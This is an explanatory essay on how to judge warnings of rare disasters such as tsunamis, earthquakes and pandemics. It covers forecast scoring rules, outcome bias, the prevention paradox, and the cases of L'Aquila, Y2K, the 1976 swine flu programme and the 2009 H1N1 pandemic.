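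The ROC curve does not show the base rate, the consequences of errors or which threshold the centre uses. At the centre's usual threshold, 72% of its warnings are false, even though the area under the curve is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

### The Molchan diagram

Earthquake forecasters cannot count harmless occasions in the same way, because an earthquake could strike on any day and an alarm may last for months. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) describes a diagram that many of them use instead. It plots the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time, or of time and area, under alarm. Guessing gives a straight line between two extremes: with no alarms, every earthquake is missed, and with a permanent alarm, none are. Alarms that cover 10% of the time should catch 10% of earthquakes by luck, so a method that catches 40% with the same coverage has some skill. *ANADEF*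 (2026), a forecasting method, uses the hit rate minus the share under alarm as one of its measures, which is closely related to Peirce's score.

It is hard to decide how many successes to expect by chance, a problem that Luen and Stark (2008) call "knotty" in *Testing earthquake predictions*. A permanent alarm over Japan would catch many strong earthquakes while covering little of the world map. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual correction, which weights each place by how many earthquakes it has had in the past. Earthquakes also cluster in time, so declaring an alarm after every large one would catch many aftershocks without any special insight.

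The diagram also leaves out the number of alarms. Suppose each of Hawaii's 16 or so warnings in half a century lasted half a day. Together they would have covered about 0.04% of the time. If they caught all four destructive tsunamis, Hawaii's system would look nearly perfect on the diagram, even though three-quarters of its warnings were false. The diagram suits alarms whose cost grows with their length, such as keeping rescue teams on standby, but most of the cost of an evacuation is the same however long it lasts.

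### Why scores shrink as events get rarer

Many forecast scores fall towards zero as the events become more extreme. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed this in *The extreme dependency score*, using 6,266 rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate, Peirce's score and Gilbert's score all fell. They warned that this gives the "misleading impression" that nobody can forecast rare events with skill.

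In the invented example below, the forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events, and the hit rate is the fourth root of the base rate. Someone who issued the same number of warnings at random would have a hit rate equal to the base rate.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hit rate compared with guessing | Peirce's score | Gilbert's score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 6 times | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
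| 1% | 32% | 32 times | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 178 times | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 times | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row the forecaster does 1,000 times better than guesswork but has a Peirce score of only 0.10.

Using the same warning system on a coast with fewer tsunamis doesn't change its hit rate or false alarm rate, so Peirce's score, which is the first minus the second, doesn't change either. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) therefore uses this score as the main measure for rare weather. The score falls only when the events become more extreme and the forecaster catches a smaller share of them.

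Stephenson and colleagues' own score measures how quickly the hits disappear as events become rarer, but it ignores false alarms, so anyone who always warns gets a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson replaced it with the extremal dependence index in the last column of the table. With hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*, it is

(log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*).

Random guessing scores 0, because *H* and *F* are then equal. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, says researchers have used a symmetric version of the index to check rain forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office.

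A serious limitation of the index is that it cannot show whether a tsunami centre chose a sensible warning threshold. Ferro and Stephenson advise calculating it only after adjusting the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. Tsunami centres deliberately warn several times as often as dangerous waves arrive, and the adjustment removes the effect of that choice. The index can still show how good the forecasts behind the warnings are.

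### Scoring a stated probability

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. The two most common ways to score them both give a penalty, so lower is better:

- The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950, and the psychologist Yates called it by far the most widely used rule of its kind.
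- The **logarithmic score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

With either score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. But the two scores treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% on each occasion.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
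|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.0100 (1% worse) | 0.059 (6% worse) |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 (1% worse) | 0.092 (65% worse) |

If the true probability of an event is 1%, forecasts of 0.01% and 2% get almost the same Brier score on average, because both are about one percentage point off. The 0.01% forecast scores very slightly better.

Overstating and understating a disaster's probability have very different consequences. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and a $10 million evacuation would prevent a $5 billion loss if the disaster happened. Evacuating is then worthwhile above a probability of 0.2%. An official who is told 1% or 2% evacuates each time and spends $10 million. An official who is told 0.01% never evacuates and loses an average of $50 million per occasion.

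Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, explains scores of this kind as averages of the losses that users with different decision thresholds could have avoided. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0 to 100% equally. Forecasting 0.01% instead of 1% misleads only users with thresholds between those two figures, about 1% of the range. The logarithmic score gives low thresholds much more weight, so it is the better choice for disasters, where the loss is many times the cost of acting and users should therefore act at low probabilities.

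The logarithmic score does not include the actual costs of false alarms and missed disasters, so an official who knows those costs should calculate the value of the forecasts directly. The score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who even once gives a 0% chance to a disaster that then happens. This is harsh but reasonable, because the forecaster claimed that the disaster was impossible.

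### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually look at a forecaster's record after something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn. Italy's highest court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which an appeal had reduced to two years. A trial like this covers the missing warning but not the other times when similar evidence would have led to a false alarm.

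*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of forecasting 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecast was the best possible, one was always the long-run average, and the "extremist" forecast was the best possible one plus a large constant.

| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
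| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecast scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Much of each outcome was unpredictable, so even the best possible forecast was usually too low when the outcome was extreme. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the best possible forecast also scored best on the extreme ones. The dilemma is therefore worst where warnings are based on little evidence, as they are on a coast close to the earthquake.

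The opposite mistake is to score only the alarms. Just 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts came true, and he could have avoided every false alarm by never forecasting a tornado. In a similar example from Taggart, a weather agency compares two rainfall forecasting systems only on days when the first one forecasts at least 20 millimetres. The first system's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 millimetres.

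Lerch and colleagues see no problem with grouping occasions by forecast, and they are right when the purpose is to check calibration. But ranking warning centres by their false alarms alone ignores the disasters that struck without a warning. The 75% figure for Hawaii has this weakness because it is based only on the warnings issued.

The way out is to count every occasion, including the earthquakes for which a centre issued nothing.

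### How many events are enough?

The uncertainty in a hit rate depends on the number of events, not the number of forecasts. Finley had 51 tornadoes, so his hit rate of 55% has a 95% range of about 41% to 69%. His false alarm rate is known to within about half a percentage point because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Peirce's score, which combines the two rates, has a range of about 0.39 to 0.66.

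Tsunami centres have far fewer events to score. Even if Hawaii's system warned ahead of all four destructive tsunamis between 1946 and 2006, its true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 47%, since a system with that rate would catch all four about 5% of the time. It takes about 30 tsunamis to distinguish a centre that catches 95% of them from one that catches 80%, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing the weaker centre and a 20% risk of failing the better one. At Hawaii's rate, 30 tsunamis would take 450 years.

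It takes fewer events to show that a centre is doing better than guesswork. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, calculate how likely it is that alarms covering a given share of time and area would catch a given number of earthquakes by luck. If the alarms cover 10% and there are ten earthquakes, luck catches three or more about 7% of the time and four or more about 1% of the time, so four hits are convincing. If a tsunami centre warns after one earthquake in ten, its chance of catching four tsunamis out of four by guessing is one in 10,000.

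This calculation assumes that researchers tested only one method. *Testing the seismic quiescence hypothesis through retrospective trials of alarm-based earthquake prediction* describes an experiment in which researchers tried 210 versions of a method on four large earthquakes. If all 210 were worthless, up to about ten would still be expected to pass a test that a worthless method passes by luck 5% of the time. The researchers therefore singled out the versions that had already done well in a separate learning period.

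Judging stated probabilities takes many occasions too. If the true probability of a disaster is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none happens in 100 occasions, and then a forecaster who said 0.01% does better than one who said 1% on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The logarithmic score needs about 300 occasions to have a 95% chance of favouring the right forecaster, and the Brier score needs roughly 1,000. Lerch and colleagues found a similar problem with scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. If none occurs during the test period, the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability gets the best score.

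Researchers can collect enough events sooner by combining records from several coasts or by counting smaller waves, which are more common. Combining coasts assumes that their records are comparable, although some centres have less time to warn than others. Counting smaller waves assumes that skill at forecasting them carries over to large ones, but a centre that forecasts half-metre waves well may still miss a ten-metre one. Forecasts for many places after the same earthquake are not separate tests, because one wrong magnitude can make them all wrong. The trial on thirteen Mediterranean earthquakes included only six recorded tsunamis, so for judging misses its sample size is closer to six events than to hundreds of forecasts.

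## What does one failed alarm say about whoever raised it?

One false alarm is usually weak evidence against the person or warning centre that raised it, but how weak depends on the probability they stated. A forecaster who gave a tsunami a 10% chance expected no wave nine times in ten, so a false alarm counts against them less than it would if they had said 90%. Most people instead judge a decision by how it turned out, a habit psychologists call **outcome bias**, and they punish a missed disaster far more than a needless alarm.

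### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed the man. The two versions differed only in the result, which the physician could not have known.

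The students saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and showed each person only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of about one standard deviation.

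Some people judge a decision by its result even though they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no, although their own ratings showed the bias. In the larger study, only 44 people said the result should not count, and their ratings showed the bias too. Most of the others thought it should count.

One false alarm is some evidence about the centre that raised it. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be informative when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result suggests that the odds were worse than they seemed. They also accept that it can be informative when the same choice comes up repeatedly, just as drawing cards from an unknown deck gradually reveals how many are red. Their medical cases ruled out both reasons by stating the odds. With real warnings, the public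 seldom knows what a centre's staff saw on their screens, and the same centre will warn again. It is still a mistake to give one false alarm too much weight, or to draw the opposite conclusion from the one it supports.

Students made the second mistake in another of their experiments. They imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. The classmate tried a deck of unknown make-up, then switched to an ordinary one. Switching was sensible if the unknown deck had just lost, and less so if it had just won. But of the 29 students whose classmate lost both times, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose again and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

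### What a single non-event is worth

Suppose one forecaster gives a tsunami a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and no tsunami comes. The first gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by 52 to 48.

Each further non-event multiplies the odds by 1.1, provided the occasions are independent. Evacuations on several coasts after one earthquake, for example, are not independent of each other. It takes 32 non-events to reach odds of 20 to 1. A tsunami would shift the odds by a factor of 10 in favour of the 10% forecaster, cancelling about 24 non-events.

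The table compares other forecasters with the one who said 1%.

| Stated probability | One non-event favours the 1% forecaster by | Non-events needed for odds of 20 to 1 | One event favours the other forecaster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 296 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 32 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 2 | 90 |

One failed alarm cuts the odds that a forecaster is reliable by a factor of about 10 if they gave the disaster a 90% chance, but barely changes those odds if they gave it 2%.

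The calculation also works for a centre that only issues warnings, without probabilities. In the invented example used earlier, 28% of the good centre's warnings come true. A useless centre that warned at random would be right 2% of the time, the base rate. One false alarm therefore raises the odds that the centre is useless by a factor of 1.4, and it would take ten in a row to raise them by a factor of 20. One correct warning raises the odds that the centre is good by a factor of 14.

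### Warnings that give no probability

According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the year-2000 computer problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether the problem would be "a bump in the road" or cause a major worldwide recession. His statement was honest, but no outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

Words such as "may" and "could" also make a warning hard to judge, because they do not give a probability. Suppose one forecaster says that a tsunami may come, a rival puts the chance at 1%, and no tsunami comes. If "may" meant 2%, the odds that the first forecaster was right rather than the rival barely fall. If it meant 50%, those odds roughly halve. Without the number, critics will assume that it was high and defenders that it was low, and neither can be shown to be wrong.

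A plain yes-or-no alert can still be scored if the centre publishes its threshold, such as the 2% chance implied by Italy's 98th percentile.

### Better safe than sorry

Officials often defend a false alarm by saying that it is better to be safe than sorry, as Chile's president did, in nearly those words, after the long alert of July 2025. The cost-loss rule shows when this is true. With the earlier figures of $50 million for an evacuation and $5 billion for the loss, evacuating is worthwhile at a 2% chance, but at 0.01% it costs 100 times the expected loss it prevents. Officials could say the same thing in both cases, so the slogan can excuse any alarm. Anyone who relies on it ought to be able to say roughly how likely the danger seemed and why that was enough to justify the alarm.

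The defence is suspect if nobody set a threshold beforehand. Outsiders can check whether staff followed a written rule, but officials who make up a rule afterwards can fit it to whatever they did. Staff may have good reasons to depart from a rule, since no table covers every earthquake, but they should record those reasons at the time.

It also fails if staff ignored evidence they already had. When Washington State sounded its sirens in November 2026, staff were acting on a federal message that covered part of Alaska but not Washington. Setting off the sirens would have been a bad decision even if a wave had arrived that night by coincidence. There would then probably have been no apology, and perhaps some praise.

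If the probabilities a centre gives are well above how often the disasters happen, that is another bad sign, but it takes a record of past warnings to see it. If a centre's 30% warnings are well calibrated, ten in a row will be false alarms only about 3% of the time, so ten straight false alarms are good grounds for doubt. With well-calibrated 10% warnings, ten straight false alarms would happen about 35% of the time, so they are very weak evidence against the centre.

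An alarm that was justified when staff raised it can stop being justified if they are slow to cancel it. If new readings cut the chance of a dangerous wave from 2% to 0.01%, the risk is now too small to justify keeping people out. The threshold for ending an evacuation should be above zero but lower than the one for starting it, because most of the harm and expense comes from moving people in the first place. Some seismologists criticized the Californian warning of June 2005 for being canceled too slowly.

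### When nothing happens because people acted

Evacuating a coast does not stop the wave, so tide gauges will show afterwards whether the forecast was right. Other warnings lead people to prevent the disaster, and when they succeed, the warning looks unnecessary. Because of this **prevention paradox**, anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, and sometimes the claim is true.

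The standard example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, and a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed people twice and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while. There were hundreds of such problems but no serious disruption. The committee concluded that the preparations were justified.

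In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K was unproductive or at least misdirected. He had also published articles mocking the scare in 1999, which suggests that his later judgement wasn't just outcome bias. The Australian Treasury was fairly calm at the time too. According to the Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it thought that firms could plan around the problem because they knew exactly when it would come, and that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

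The quiet New Year in America cannot settle how large the danger was. A small danger would have caused little trouble anyway, and $100 billion of repairs should have dealt with a large one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The useful evidence comes from places that prepared little, where the two sides would have expected different outcomes.

Those places were quiet as well. In a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), Quiggin calls the fact that countries which did almost nothing were unaffected "clear evidence that the risks were overstated". The committee's own forecast points the same way. In early 1999 it had expected no major breakdown at home and the most serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Its final report admits that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offers four explanations:

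- Nobody had good information about how far other countries depended on computers, or how well they had prepared.
- Late starters did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. They copied methods that others had developed, and many simply set their clocks back.
- Multinational companies pushed the countries where they operated to prepare.
- Contingency plans worked better than expected, with extra staff on standby and some services run by hand.

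These explanations are reasonable, but they help the committee less than it seems to think. If two months of borrowed methods, reset clocks and standby staff were enough, then much of the American effort added little safety. The best reply is that the late starters could catch up with so little effort only because others had already worked out how. America was also more computerised than most of the countries that did little, so its risk was probably greater.

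The committee also suspected that governments were hiding failures. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, though news services had reported some in those countries. Such underreporting could conceal many small faults but hardly a national power cut.

A direct test would have been to run unrepaired copies of important programs with their clocks set forward, and to publish how many failed and how badly. Quiggin complains that the evidence of this kind was anecdotal. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. The committee reports that tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. By then organisations had spent most of the money.

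Comparing firms within one country would also have been fairer than comparing Italy with the United States. In a later post, *Y2K*, Quiggin notes that even an American report that claimed the repairs had succeeded found that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed. He adds that almost no peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits, and that 25 years later hardly anyone has changed their mind.

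The problem was probably real but smaller than the spending implied. The lack of serious trouble abroad doesn't show that a large American bank could safely have done nothing. The better criticism of the alarm is that nobody properly tested its main assumptions until it was almost too late to save any money. That was a fault regardless of what happened on 1 January.

### Near misses that reassure

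A near miss is an event that might well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should worry people, but it often reassures them. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, gave members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters a choice about flood insurance. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less cover than the others, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In a second study, people who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane.

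The earlier arithmetic can measure this mistake. Suppose that a dangerous wave follows either 10% or 1% of warnings, and nobody knows which. Suppose also that half of these waves arrive at low tide and flood nothing. The probability that a warning is followed by a dangerous wave at low tide is then 5% if the 10% figure is right and 0.5% if the 1% figure is right. Seeing such a wave therefore favours the 10% figure by a factor of 10, as much as a flood would. Someone who records it only as "no flood" will instead shift slightly towards the 1% figure, by a factor of 1.05.

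How people interpret a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. *Close encounters* (Dillon) suggests that a harmless escape makes people think the hazard is less dangerous, without changing how likely they think it is. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) traced part of the effect to optimism, which rose after escapes that left no visible damage.

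These studies mostly used imagined situations, and the real hurricanes of 1996 gave little sign of such an effect in South Carolina. But *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes some evidence from a real disaster. Research on aftershock warnings in California after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 found that people who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too.

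After a false alarm, a warning centre can tell people how close the water came, for example that the wave would have flooded the harbour front if it had arrived six hours later. It should say so only when it is true. A 10-centimetre wave at high tide is not a near miss, and calling every false alarm a near miss would be no more informative than saying "better safe than sorry".

### L'Aquila and the uneven blame

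In early 2009 a series of small tremors alarmed the people of L'Aquila, in central Italy. On 31 March a panel of experts called the Major Risks Commission met to discuss the tremors. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

In the trial that followed, the experts were charged with negligently playing down the risk, though much of the foreign press described the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had made reassuring public statements around the time of the meeting. Rosen, writing for the science magazine Eos, reports a wiretap in which his superior, Guido Bertolaso, called the meeting a "media move" to calm the public. The wiretap also implicated Bertolaso in spreading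 the idea that the tremors made the town safer by releasing energy.

That idea was wrong. An earthquake one magnitude larger releases about 32 times the energy, so it would take some 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much as the earthquake of 6 April. The town would have been misled even if the tremors had died away, as most such series do, but then nobody would have stood trial.

In October 2012, after 13 months of hearings, the court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years. The judge, Marco Billi, explained the verdict in 943 pages. Physics World quotes him as saying that the defendants had taken part in a "media operation" in a "conscious and uncritical" way. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that the prosecution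 had not proved a clear causal link. On 10 November 2014 three judges acquitted the six scientists, and people in the courtroom shouted "Shame!" The judges cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015 and upheld his conviction.

The final result seems about right, since it separated the scientists from the official who had spoken to the public. A manslaughter court can't ignore deaths, and Baron and Hershey grant that it may make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because outsiders can rarely find out what those people knew. But the earthquake was weaker evidence against the experts than the first verdict implied. If the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake that week to one in 1,000, an expert who said so would have been right, and the earthquake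 would still have come one time in 1,000. Its arrival would be strong evidence only against someone who had told people there was no danger.

No official has faced anything comparable for a false alarm. After Japan's overestimate in February 2010, an official apologised at a press conference. Another experiment by Baron and Hershey may explain why the blame is so uneven. They asked 40 people to rate, on a scale from −30 to 30, a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. People rated him 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. If he took the $200, they rated him 15.1 when the gamble would have failed and 9.3 when it would have paid off. Evacuating is like taking the $200, because its cost is fixed in advance. People rate an official a little lower when the evacuation turns out to be needless, and much lower when the official gambles on not evacuating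 and loses.

This gives officials a private cost-loss ratio that may differ from the public's. If being blamed for a missed disaster is 1,000 times as bad for a forecaster as being blamed for a false alarm, the forecaster will want to warn whenever the chance is above 0.1%, even if a 1% threshold would be best for the public. But officials can also be pushed away from warning, because the complaints before a disaster come from people who are frightened or losing money, and the heavier blame comes only afterwards, when it can no longer influence the decision. Bertolaso wanted to calm the people complaining. Japanese officials who had written cautious evacuation plans were also reluctant to carry them out because they feared a false alarm.

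Baron and Hershey found that understanding outcome bias does not eliminate it. They suggest that inquiries review a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. An inquiry into L'Aquila could have gone further by giving foreign seismologists the records of several tremor series, with names and dates removed, including some that were not followed by a large earthquake. If most of them had judged the commission's advice acceptable without knowing which series were, the deaths would have been a poor reason to condemn the advice.

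## What followed when pandemic alarms came to little?

Pandemic alarms are harder to judge than tsunami warnings, because they last for months and the response can hurt people. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that was milder than many had feared, and European politicians accused the WHO of scaring people for nothing. In early 2020 many officials and commentators played down COVID-19. Hardly anyone involved in these decisions gave the public a probability.

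### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and a recruit who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in him and three other men. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to swine flu, and many experts believed that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years and that the next was nearly due.

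*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By March the army had found 13 sick men, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

When CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell each other their figures. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, sent the government a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". He wanted a decision within two weeks, while manufacturers could still get the eggs in which they grew vaccine. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that it must be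 greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

Mathews had merged two uncertain predictions, that there would be a pandemic and that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. If an adviser gave each a 2% chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500. At 20% each, it was one in 25. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make vaccine for every American.

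Under the cost-loss rule, it is not enough for the probability of an epidemic to be above zero to justify spending $135 million, but the advisers' private estimates may have justified it. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion. If vaccination had prevented half of that loss, the programme would have been worth its cost at any probability above 4.5%, a figure within the range of the advisers' estimates. Their paper, which used a probability of 10%, came out on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

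### How the programme ended

In the second week of vaccinations, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. CDC would have done better to explain this before the programme began.

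A real problem then emerged in November, when doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis, among recently vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Only one person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu that autumn without a clear link to pigs.

Estimates of the harm differ. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of doubts about vaccines, gives one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases among 45 million people. *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, a medical review, gives 4.9 to 5.9 cases per million, or about 220 to 270. Neustadt and Fineberg put the deaths at one per two million people vaccinated, or a little over 20.

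Four days after the halt, a New York Times article called the programme a fiasco. The new health secretary soon dismissed Sencer. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the decision to protect the public first and wrote that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. But they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based on one outbreak deserved serious debate.

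Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that WHO had recommended waiting to see what happened mainly because its member states had limited ability to produce vaccine. The advice looks wise in hindsight, but WHO would probably have given it even if the danger had been greater.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

Only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent in March. *Reflections*, the last chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, argues that the government could have ordered the vaccine and delayed giving it until some agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One of the advisers, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, had asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

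CDC's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while the flu took only a few days to develop, so an epidemic could cross the country before the shots worked. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak. This seems optimistic, because the real programme reached 6.4 million people in its busiest reported week, and vaccinating all 213 million Americans in two months would have required nearly four times that pace.

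Stockpiling would not have saved much money either, because the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated $134 million. Its main benefit would have been avoiding the 20 or so deaths. If vaccinating in advance would have saved 10,000 more lives in a pandemic than waiting for the trigger, it was worth doing when the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%. If it would have saved only 1,000 more, the threshold was about 2%.

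By October the chance of a pandemic was lower than in March, because a pandemic virus would probably have turned up somewhere in the meantime. How much lower depends on how often such a virus could stay hidden for that long. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 months passed between the first outbreak and the widespread ones.

| Chance of a pandemic in March | Chance in October, if half of pandemic viruses would still be hidden | Chance in October, if one in ten would be |
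|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |

Every figure for October reaches the 0.2% threshold, but only half of them reach 2%. So giving the vaccine was more defensible than its reputation suggests, although the calculation leaves out the trust that CDC lost. The failure to make a new estimate is harder to defend. Officials reviewed the programme in June and July, but *Reflections* points out that Ford had no reason to change course as long as he heard only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

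### The pandemic of 2009

WHO declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus on 11 June 2009. Two weeks earlier, in *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic*, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) had described how governments had to act while the threat still looked modest, accepting a small but nearly certain harm from the response to guard against a danger of unknown size.

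WHO's declaration of its highest phase meant that the virus was spreading in communities in at least two regions of the world. The phase did not measure how deadly the virus was, just as a tsunami message can list the coasts a wave will reach without giving its height. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that day that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity. But some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared the highest phase, whatever the severity.

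Governments planned for severe outcomes without saying how likely they were. In July 2009 British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK. They cut it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the final count was 457. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on its response, and an official review in 2010 still judged the response proportionate.

Others were much harsher. In June 2010 a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national politicians from across the continent, approved a report by the British MP Paul Flynn. According to the committee's press release (PACE (2010)), the report found "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic, and said that large sums of public money had been wasted. Flynn also complained in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that the response had distorted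 public health priorities. The full assembly adopted a resolution expressing alarm on 24 June (PACE, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010)).

Some critics said that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who wrote that WHO had dropped severe disease from the definition shortly before H1N1 appeared. The doctors blamed rigid planning, not a conspiracy with drug companies.

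WHO had appointed a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the 1978 study, to review its response. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe severity, keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and doing too little to clear up confusion about the definition of a pandemic. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, although the formal phases depended on spread. The committee's broadest conclusion was that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. *An overview on the global response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic*, published by Science in the net, summarises a later review in which Fineberg again listed the handling of possible conflicts of interest among the problems that had damaged WHO's credibility.

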